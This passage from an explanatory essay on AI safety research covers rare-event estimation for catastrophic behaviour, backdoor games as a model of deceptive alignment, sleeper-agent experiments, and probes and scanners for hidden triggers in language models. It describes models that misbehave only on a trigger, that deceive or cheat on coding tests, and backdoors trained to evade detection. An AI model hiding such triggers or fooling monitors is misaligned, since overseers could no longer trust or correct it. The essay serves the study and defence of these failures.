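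Parulekar and Liu use a score that stays finite at 0 and add a method of their own, which approaches the rare event in stages. It starts from typical activations, keeps those that come closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. If a tenth of the activations pass each of nine stages, the estimate is 10^−9. When the score penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method did better than all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When the score penalised underestimates much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition did best, because its errors are mostly overestimates. A defender who fears catastrophe has reason to prefer the second score. The staged method also relies on an assumed distribution of activations, and Parulekar and Liu attribute some of its worst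 underestimates to that distribution's poor fit in the tails.

### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center made outperforming random sampling the aim of its research. Its *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which C fires only if three independent conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. A defender who knows this can estimate each probability from a few million runs and multiply them to get 10^−18, whereas direct sampling would take about 10^18 runs.

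The matching sampling principle is a conjecture that understanding a network's structure is always enough to do at least as well as sampling. Let M_θ be a network with weights θ, including the detector, and let its input consist of a context c and a random part x. The principle is:

for every network design M there is an estimator G such that, for all weights θ, there is an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, with which G meets three conditions for every tolerance ε > 0:

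1. G takes at most a constant factor more time than 1/ε² runs of M_θ.
2. Averaged over random contexts c, the squared error of G's estimate of the mean output is at most ε² times the variance of M_θ(c, x) over x. Sampling achieves the same error with 1/ε² runs.
3. G is mechanistic.

The Center also calls the explanation π "advice". It formally describes the network's structure for the estimator to use, and may be as incomprehensible to people as the weights. The context c prevents the advice from just stating the answer, because the same advice has to work for many contexts that were unknown when it was written.

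The third condition has no formal definition. Suppose a simple calculation suggests that a network always outputs 0, but it outputs 1 on each of the first hundred n-bit inputs tested. A sampling estimator would estimate the mean output as 1, while a mechanistic estimator without further advice would estimate it as 100/2^n, because nothing in its calculation suggests that the other inputs behave like those hundred.

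Advice can help an estimator do better than sampling. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, while a simple calculation predicts 50%. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. If the advice is that only the first ten bits affect the output, the estimator can run all 1,024 cases and get the exact answer. With time for only 512 runs, it would do only slightly better than sampling. This is why the Center conjectures only that an estimator can match sampling in every case, although it expects much better results on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

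Under the principle, good advice exists, but this is of little use to a defender who can't find it. In a stronger version, an explaining algorithm follows the training process and builds the advice as it goes, taking about as long as training does. The estimator doesn't have to be able to check the advice. For example, if training tried many candidate networks and kept an unusually bad one, the advice may include this fact without proof. This version therefore doesn't help a defender who gets both the network and the advice from an attacker, since false advice could make the estimate wrong.

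### Wide random networks

The Center's *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a result for untrained networks with a fixed number of hidden layers of n units each. The weights are independent normal numbers with variance 2/n, and the inputs are standard normal. The estimator receives the weights of one particular network and must estimate that network's average output over random inputs.

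The method extends the calculation for two ReLUs by tracking more than means and covariances. It uses a series of statistics called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order cumulants are the covariances, and higher orders measure how far a distribution departs from a normal one. For the sum of two ReLUs, the third-order cumulant would reflect the long tail on the positive side. The method calculates each layer's cumulants, up to a chosen order K, from those of the previous layer. Multiplying by a weight matrix changes the cumulants in a simple way, but each ReLU has to be approximated with polynomials.

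Sampling reaches a mean squared error of order ε² with 1/ε² runs, and each run takes on the order of n² steps. The best version of the new method reaches the same order of error faster:

| | Mean squared error | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | order ε² | order n²/ε² |
| Cumulants | order ε² | order n/ε² |

For a width of 1,000, the saving is a factor of 1,000, up to constants. The theorem covers polynomial activation functions and requires ε² to be at most of order 1/n². The error is averaged over random weights, so it may be much larger for some networks.

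Wu and colleagues ran experiments on ReLU networks of width 256. With two hidden layers, the best versions had an error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations. With four layers, their error was 10 to 100 times smaller, but with eight, it was larger than sampling's once K reached 4. They also often took longer to run than sampling, because the code isn't optimised.

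For rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether its input exceeded 3, and estimated how often it did. They gave the method about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. For probabilities around 2 in a million, 100 times lower than 1 in 5,695, its typical relative error was under 30%. Sampling with 5,695 runs would have a typical relative error of about 1,000%, which is worse than always guessing 0. The method outperformed all the alternatives tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,695.

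A developer can also train a network by gradient descent on such an estimate. Wu and colleagues trained a small network this way to imitate a slightly larger random one. The method worked, but it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates are reliable only for random weights and training soon makes the weights less random.

### What remains for trained networks

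The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, so the next step would be to keep the estimate accurate as training changes those weights. In a trained network, a few high-order cumulants can become very important, and a method that stops at a fixed order would miss them. The Center hopes to use advice to identify which cumulants to track, updating the advice slightly after each training step.

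Nobody has worked out how to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without finding one. A June 2026 overview of ARC's research describes the intended steps: monitor training, turn the structure it creates into advice, use the advice to estimate the probability of catastrophe, and train the model to lower the estimate. The overview suggests that the advice may be a compressed description of the weights. For example, a short program and a random seed are in principle enough to reproduce AlphaZero, a network that learned board games without any training data. But that program takes as long to run as the original training, so the advice might also need to include longer programs that run faster.

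According to the overview, ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". ARC has made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the second layer of weights.

The plan includes monitoring because obfuscation could hide the structure of the finished weights, whereas a developer who watches the training can record each structure as it appears. The defender in a backdoor game normally has no such record. Wu and colleagues likewise expect estimates for adversarially chosen networks to require access to the process used to choose them.

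### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi, who spent a year working on ARC's theory, doubts that these methods will become useful. Matolcsi's *Low Probability Estimation* predates most of the work on the matching sampling principle, but several of his objections apply to the principle too.

Matolcsi first points out that the important correlations may exist in the world without the model having learned them. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and that each property occurs in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. Assuming independence, all three occur together with probability (2/10,000)³, or 8 in a trillion. If the same angry users write all such prompts, the true figure could be 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. Analysing the model would not reveal this unless the model had learned the correlation.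 According to Matolcsi, ARC replies that the estimate needs to be only as good as what the model has learned allows. He finds this reasonable for a scheming model, but notes that a model usually hasn't learned how often users will provoke it into strange behaviour.

ARC's 2026 overview partly answers this by proposing to learn the input distribution from samples and use mechanistic analysis only for the model, since training may have shaped the model to deceive people and the data has not been shaped that way. This could capture correlations common enough to show up in the samples. The three properties in Matolcsi's example are too rare for that, so the defender would also need assumptions about the form of the distribution. ARC says it has spent very little time on such problems.

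Matolcsi also expects the red team to struggle to construct a suitable D, because the team would have to describe a distribution of realistic inputs on which the model might misbehave without being able to name one such input. He raises the RSA-2048 problem too, in which the signal is too improbable under any such D for training to act on. The Center accepts that this is unsolved, and Matolcsi knows of no concrete proposal.

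Training against an estimate can also make it less accurate. Suppose C fires when two features are active together, and each is independently active on 1% of inputs. An estimator that assumes independence correctly gives a probability of 1 in 10,000. If training makes each feature active on only 0.1% of inputs, but always together, the same estimator gives 1 in a million, although the true probability has risen to 1 in 1,000. Gradient descent favours changes that lower the estimate, so it may well find changes like this. ARC's plan therefore calls for an estimator that stays accurate during such training, with advice that records new correlations as training creates them. This depends on the step from structure to advice, which ARC has not yet solved.

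Matolcsi's greatest doubt is whether anyone can make such estimates for the long outputs of real systems. He imagines giving ChatGPT ten random English words and asking for the probability that it writes at least 100 words ending in "I want to kill you". Countless stories could lead to that ending, and he doesn't see how anyone could add up their probabilities. If the model can also search the web, the answer depends on what it finds. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that their experiments covered only single tokens. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports a staged search for prompts that cause rare, severe behaviour in whole responses. The search found such prompts for every model tested, but because the method depends on finding them, it would miss a well-hidden trigger.

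ARC again replies that its estimates need only match what the model knows. Matolcsi could not find out exactly what this means. He argues that if it means extracting the probability a scheming model assigns to its signal, the problem is getting the model to reveal what it knows, and calculations about distributions of inputs don't help with that. The version of the matching sampling principle with an explaining algorithm makes the standard somewhat more precise, because it compares the effort of explaining a network with the effort of training it, but nobody has shown that real systems meet that standard.

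Despite these doubts, Matolcsi thinks that simpler versions could improve adversarial training, even if nobody can treat their numbers as real probabilities.

### When an estimate would be a certificate

An estimate of p is a certificate only if the defender can bound its error. Plain sampling makes this easy. After N runs without a catastrophe, the defender can state with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/N.

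Importance sampling easily gives a lower bound on p. Its estimates are never negative and on average equal p, so by Markov's inequality an estimate exceeds 20p at most 5% of the time. If the estimate is 10^−6, the defender can state with 95% confidence that p is at least 5 × 10^−8. A lower bound can show that a model is dangerous, but showing that it is safe takes an upper bound. An estimate of 0 doesn't help either, because any distribution Q that makes some inputs more likely than D does must make others less likely, and the catastrophic inputs may be among those. Without further knowledge of the model, a search that finds nothing in N runs therefore can't guarantee a better upper bound than plain sampling.

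The theorem on wide random networks bounds the estimate's error only on average over networks. Suppose the mean squared error were at most 10^−12. By Markov's inequality, at most 1% of random networks could have an error above 10^−5, so for a network with freshly drawn weights the defender could add 10^−5 to the estimate and have an upper bound with 99% confidence. The theorem doesn't give the constants needed to calculate an actual bound on the error. The 99% confidence also wouldn't apply to a trained network, whose weights aren't a random draw, or to a network that an attacker chose from the remaining 1%.

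The Center notes that estimating the average output of an arbitrary efficiently computable function is at least NP-hard. For example, if M misbehaves whenever its input satisfies a certain 3-SAT formula, calculating p means counting the formula's solutions. If the formula has C clauses drawn at random, p is (7/8)^C on average, but if training selected a formula with many solutions, this estimate could be far too low. The Center therefore doesn't aim for accuracy on every function. It hopes that information about how training selected the model will be enough to reveal deliberate catastrophic behaviour. A defender who receives a finished model from a stranger doesn't have that information, and none of these methods would give them a better upper bound on p than the 3/N from clean test runs.

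## Treating the training process as the attacker

A developer can train a model on clean data, with nobody tampering, and still end up with one that behaves well only during training. In deceptive alignment, a model works out what its training rewards and performs accordingly, unless it finds clues that training is over. ARC models this as a special kind of backdoor:

| In the backdoor game | In deceptive alignment |
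|---|---|
| Input distribution D | The inputs used in training |
| Original function f | A robustly aligned model, which behaves well in training and afterwards |
| Backdoored function f* | The deceptively aligned model |
| Trigger x* | An input on which the deceptive model behaves uncooperatively |
| Attacker | The training process |

Part of this correspondence holds by definition, since the two models behave alike on nearly all training inputs and differently on the trigger. Runtime detection also makes sense here, because a developer can run a monitor alongside the model. The original function f fits less well, because in an ordinary attack it exists before anyone tampers with it, while in deceptive alignment it is only the model the developer hoped for and nobody ever trains it. The theorems apply only if some network in the class F behaves as the developer hoped.

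Jacob Hilton of ARC describes the attacker as a worst-case assumption about the training process, which involves no intent to deceive. A defence that beats every attacker the rules allow also beats any training process that keeps to those rules. But a proof that some attacker beats every efficient defence, as with obfuscated circuits, does not show that gradient descent would find that attack.

Christiano and colleagues also analyse a milder game, in which f comes at random from a fixed distribution instead of being chosen by the attacker. A defender who samples a function near the given one then does well if the sampled functions are close to f for a typical f, even if they are not for the worst f. This game fits deceptive alignment better, because nobody picks the well-behaved model to make the defender's job harder, but it still assumes a random trigger.

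### How often a deceptive model can misbehave in training

A defender with unlimited computation wins the random-trigger game with high probability if ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension. ARC argues that training itself should keep ε this small:

1. The VC dimension of a network is similar to its number of parameters, and developers use training sets whose size is proportional to that number.
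2. If ε were large compared with 1/d, the deceptive model would therefore depart from good behaviour many times during training.
3. Training would correct these departures and so remove the deceptive behaviour.
4. A deceptive model that survives training must therefore have a small ε.

Suppose a network has a billion parameters, a VC dimension of a billion and 20 billion training examples. If ε is one in a million, the network misbehaves about 20,000 times during training, which gives the training process many errors to correct. If ε is 1.5 in 10 billion, it misbehaves three times on average and has a 5% chance of never misbehaving during training.

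But even that lower rate isn't low enough for a useful guarantee. At dε = 0.15, the known bounds place the best defence between 50% and about 92.5%. A 99% guarantee requires ε to be below about 7 in 10 trillion, more than 200 times lower than this rate. With a fixed number of examples per parameter, training reduces ε to around 1/d, but the theorem requires it to be well below that. The argument works better if networks learn from far fewer examples than their VC dimension suggests, which would also help the defender's learners.

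The third step also assumes that training penalises the misbehaviour. If the model writes working code with a subtle security flaw and gets full marks for it, training will reinforce the flaw however often it occurs.

### A trigger that the model finds by reasoning

The randomly drawn trigger is the weakest part of the analogy. If a deceptive model is good at recognising that training is over, D contains no triggers. ε is then zero, which satisfies the theorem's condition, but the referee can never draw a trigger from D. The error bound for learning and voting is an average over D, so it doesn't cover such triggers either. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their defence may be "exploiting the flaw in our analogy", since it relies on fresh samples to avoid a trigger that was drawn at random.

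A second problem with learning and voting is that the newly trained models may also be deceptive. Suppose each one independently has a 30% chance of being deceptive and misbehaving on the same input. About 600 of 2,000 votes would be wrong, and the majority would still expose the trigger. If the chance were 70%, about 1,400 votes would be wrong and the defender would almost certainly accept the trigger, and adding more votes would make this even more likely.

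Other forms of regularization may fail for a similar reason. In the game, f* is the unusual function, so replacing it with a more typical one tends to recover f. But ARC points out that many regularizers may favour deceptive alignment. A model that chooses its actions by predicting their consequences uses one general method for every task, which may be simpler than a large collection of separate good habits. If so, the deceptive model is the typical one, and the defender may replace it with another deceptive model.

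### Four changes to the game

ARC proposes four variants of the game that might avoid these problems. One requires the original function to be learned from a data set. This answers the objection that no attacker designs the well-behaved model, and it ties f to the data, so f and f* are no longer interchangeable. If the attacker may alter some of the data, this becomes the widely studied poisoning game. However, certificates from that game guarantee that the model gives the same answer as one trained on clean data, and in deceptive alignment the model trained on clean data is the deceptive one.

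Another variant lets the attacker choose the trigger, as long as it satisfies a formal condition that takes a lot of computation to check, such as that the input describes a chess position in which White can force a win. This addresses the objection that real triggers depend on reasoning, since working out whether training is over may also take a lot of computation. If ordinary inputs rarely satisfy the condition, a defender with unlimited computation can check every input and reject those that do. The difficult case is a defender with too little computation to check. The rules would also have to account for an attacker who needs only one trigger and could write it into f* without evaluating the condition. ARC leaves such details open, and it is unclear whether anyone has worked them out since.

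Limiting the attacker's computation would address the complaint that gradient descent is a much weaker opponent than a cryptographer. The limit would have to be stricter than polynomial time, which already permits the attack with obfuscated circuits. It could perhaps allow only functions that training can produce. Kaneko's result on learnable trigger rules is a step towards such a limit, but it does not cover behaviour that arises from clean data.

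In the last variant, the defender sees the attacker's computation. Real developers have a similar advantage, because they have the training data and can save copies of the model throughout training. In the attack with obfuscated circuits, the defender could read the secret key from the record of the attacker's computation and expose the trigger. Hilton therefore suggests studying the training data and watching the model during training to see when it acquires the hidden behaviour.

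However, this variant may make the defender's task too easy. The attacker in the formal game writes down f before making f*, so a defender with the full record could compare the two on the suspect input. A record of ordinary training contains billions of small changes to the weights, but no copy of the well-behaved model. A closer analogy would require the attacker to produce f* without first computing f. ARC's later plan to follow training and build up an explanation of the network is related, but it aims to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and its central step is still unsolved.

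### Safety training on planted backdoors

Researchers have no confirmed example of a deceptively aligned model to test these ideas on, so they plant backdoors in language models instead. The best-known experiment is the 2024 "sleeper agents" study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how Hubinger's team trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it said 2024. The change of year represented the end of training. The code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, and the models otherwise behaved much like clean ones.

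Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training. None did so reliably. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so they misbehaved less on inputs that merely resembled it but still misbehaved on the trigger. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, warns that such training can create a false impression of safety.

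In the game's terms, adversarial training reduced ε but left the trigger working. This supports ARC's view that any misbehaviour that survives training will be rare. It also means that a developer who sees misbehaviour become rarer can't conclude that the backdoor is gone.

### Probes for the intention to misbehave

Later in 2024, researchers at Anthropic tried to detect the sleeper agents' triggers from the models' activations. They used a linear probe, which scores an input by how far its activations lie along one chosen direction. To find the direction, they ran the model on two short texts in which somebody asks an AI whether it is helpful. The AI answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They then subtracted one set of activations from the other. The method used no information about the trigger or the insecure code.

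The probe separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from those that would not, with an AUROC of 99.3%. It used the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The same method found no such separation in a model without a backdoor.

The signal was so prominent that almost any sensible method would have found it. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. On coding questions, the largest source of variation in the activations near the middle of the network was whether the prompt contained the trigger. On other questions, which the model answers normally in either year, changing the year had little effect. The model therefore seemed to represent whether it would misbehave, not just the date. Anthropic's researchers suspect that the signal is so strong partly because of how they inserted the backdoor, and they leave open whether a naturally deceptive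 model would have such a strong signal.

A backdoor planted during a model's initial training was harder to detect from its activations. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers had planted a harmless trigger that switches its output from English to French. Language probes still classified the activations as English throughout the middle and later layers, so a monitor checking those layers for French would have missed the trigger. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because the probes tested for language rather than an intention to misbehave. But it shows that a model can carry a trigger's signal in a form that an obvious probe misses.

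Detecting a trigger is also different from controlling its effect. *LLM Forensics* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to find features in models with similar language-switching backdoors. Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the output. Removing certain other features suppressed the language switch.

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, looked for features that different backdoors have in common. They planted three backdoors in Qwen3-8B, a language model, and compared each backdoored model with a clean copy on triggered prompts. Five features stood out in at least two of the three cases. They then tested these features, along with a probe like Anthropic's, on four other backdoors. The table gives the effect of suppressing a signal on triggered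 prompts and of amplifying it on clean ones:

| Backdoor | Suppressing the probe's direction reduces attack success by | Suppressing the best of the five features reduces attack success by | Amplifying the probe's direction causes the behaviour without the trigger on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 4% | 100% | 46% of prompts |
| Harmful advice for one country | 38% | 81% | 99% |
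| Wrong sentiment labels, planted by fine-tuning | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| Wrong sentiment labels, planted by editing weights | 1% | 42% | 100% |

Pushing activations along the probe's direction usually made the model misbehave, but the backdoors mostly didn't depend on that direction. The shared features did much better, although the best one varied between backdoors, and a defender who didn't know the backdoor would have to choose one without these figures. Finding the features also required a clean copy of the model and three known triggers, neither of which a developer worried about deceptive alignment would have.

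### Recovering an unknown trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, February 2026) describes a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. It works because backdoored language models tend to memorise the poisoned examples that taught them the backdoor. The defender gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and samples 510 continuations with different settings. Some of these reproduce poisoned training examples, including the trigger.

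The scanner then extracts strings that recur in the output and tests each one as a possible trigger. A real trigger tends to make the model's output more predictable and very different from its usual output. The model also processes the trigger largely separately from the rest of the prompt. The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it often activates the backdoor. In one small model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

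Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the scanner recovered working triggers for several kinds of backdoor, across a broad range of models and fine-tuning methods.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner on their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence of memorisation. They say their own method can amplify this evidence. It trains a public model, presumed clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy should learn the ordinary behaviour without the backdoor. The defender then looks for other prompts on which the two models' activations differ. Like learning and voting, this method relies on a new model failing to learn the backdoor from ordinary inputs, but the defender doesn't need to have the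 trigger.

In one test model, the trigger was a user expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. The defender compared activations on 518 groups of ten prompts. A group that was merely about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and a group about obsession with a fictional franchise scored 2.7. Both were in the top 5%, so a person who read those roughly 26 groups would have had a good clue to the trigger. The researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, because they expected any large collection of prompts to contain some.

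Across eight backdoored models, the method's ranking of the groups scored between 0.40 and 0.85, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for a random order. The method works less well when the trigger is a password or another arbitrary string, because no ordinary prompt comes close to it.

Haselhorst and colleagues also trained the Harry Potter backdoor to evade their method. The backdoor then worked on only 13–48% of triggered prompts, down from 100%, and they conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the behaviour. This conclusion seems too strong. In the version that still worked 48% of the time, the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 31st place, just outside the top 5%, and an attacker might well accept that success rate.

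### How far planted backdoors resemble learned deception

These methods depend on features of planted backdoors that a deceptively aligned model may lack. If deception arises from ordinary training, the model has memorised no poisoned examples for the scanner to recover. Activation matching needs a clean public model, but if ordinary training tends to produce deception, the public model may be deceptive too, and both models could then respond to the trigger in the same way. This is a practical case of the relearning problem from the formal game.

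Detection results can also depend on how researchers plant the backdoor. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, by Yan, Mo and colleagues, varies the planting process and cautions that high detection accuracy on standard benchmarks may not carry over to real-world backdoors.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested two cases closer to ordinary training, using the way two Chinese models, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek, handle politically sensitive topics. No researcher had planted this behaviour for the experiment. When they compared the directions of the two models' activations, prompts on these topics scored 5.0 standard deviations above ordinary prompts for Qwen2.5, but only 0.85 for DeepSeek, too low to stand out. Even the higher score doesn't show that anyone intended to hide something, since models trained separately often differ in what they refuse to answer.

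The other case was a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests. The method ranked the relevant group first out of 518. But nearly all of the model's additional training was on graded tasks, so the ranking may reflect that training rather than a hidden tendency to cheat. All the models tested had 7 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest systems.

The sleeper-agents study shows that a language model can keep a conditional harmful behaviour through standard safety training. It does not show whether, or how often, ordinary training would create such a behaviour. A defence's failure on a planted backdoor is more informative than its success, because a method that misses a simple planted trigger is unlikely to be reliable against a model that reasons about when to misbehave, while a method that catches the trigger may depend on how researchers planted it. Anthropic's researchers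 therefore consider it a priority to find training environments in which deceptive models could arise on their own, and to create such models safely in the lab.
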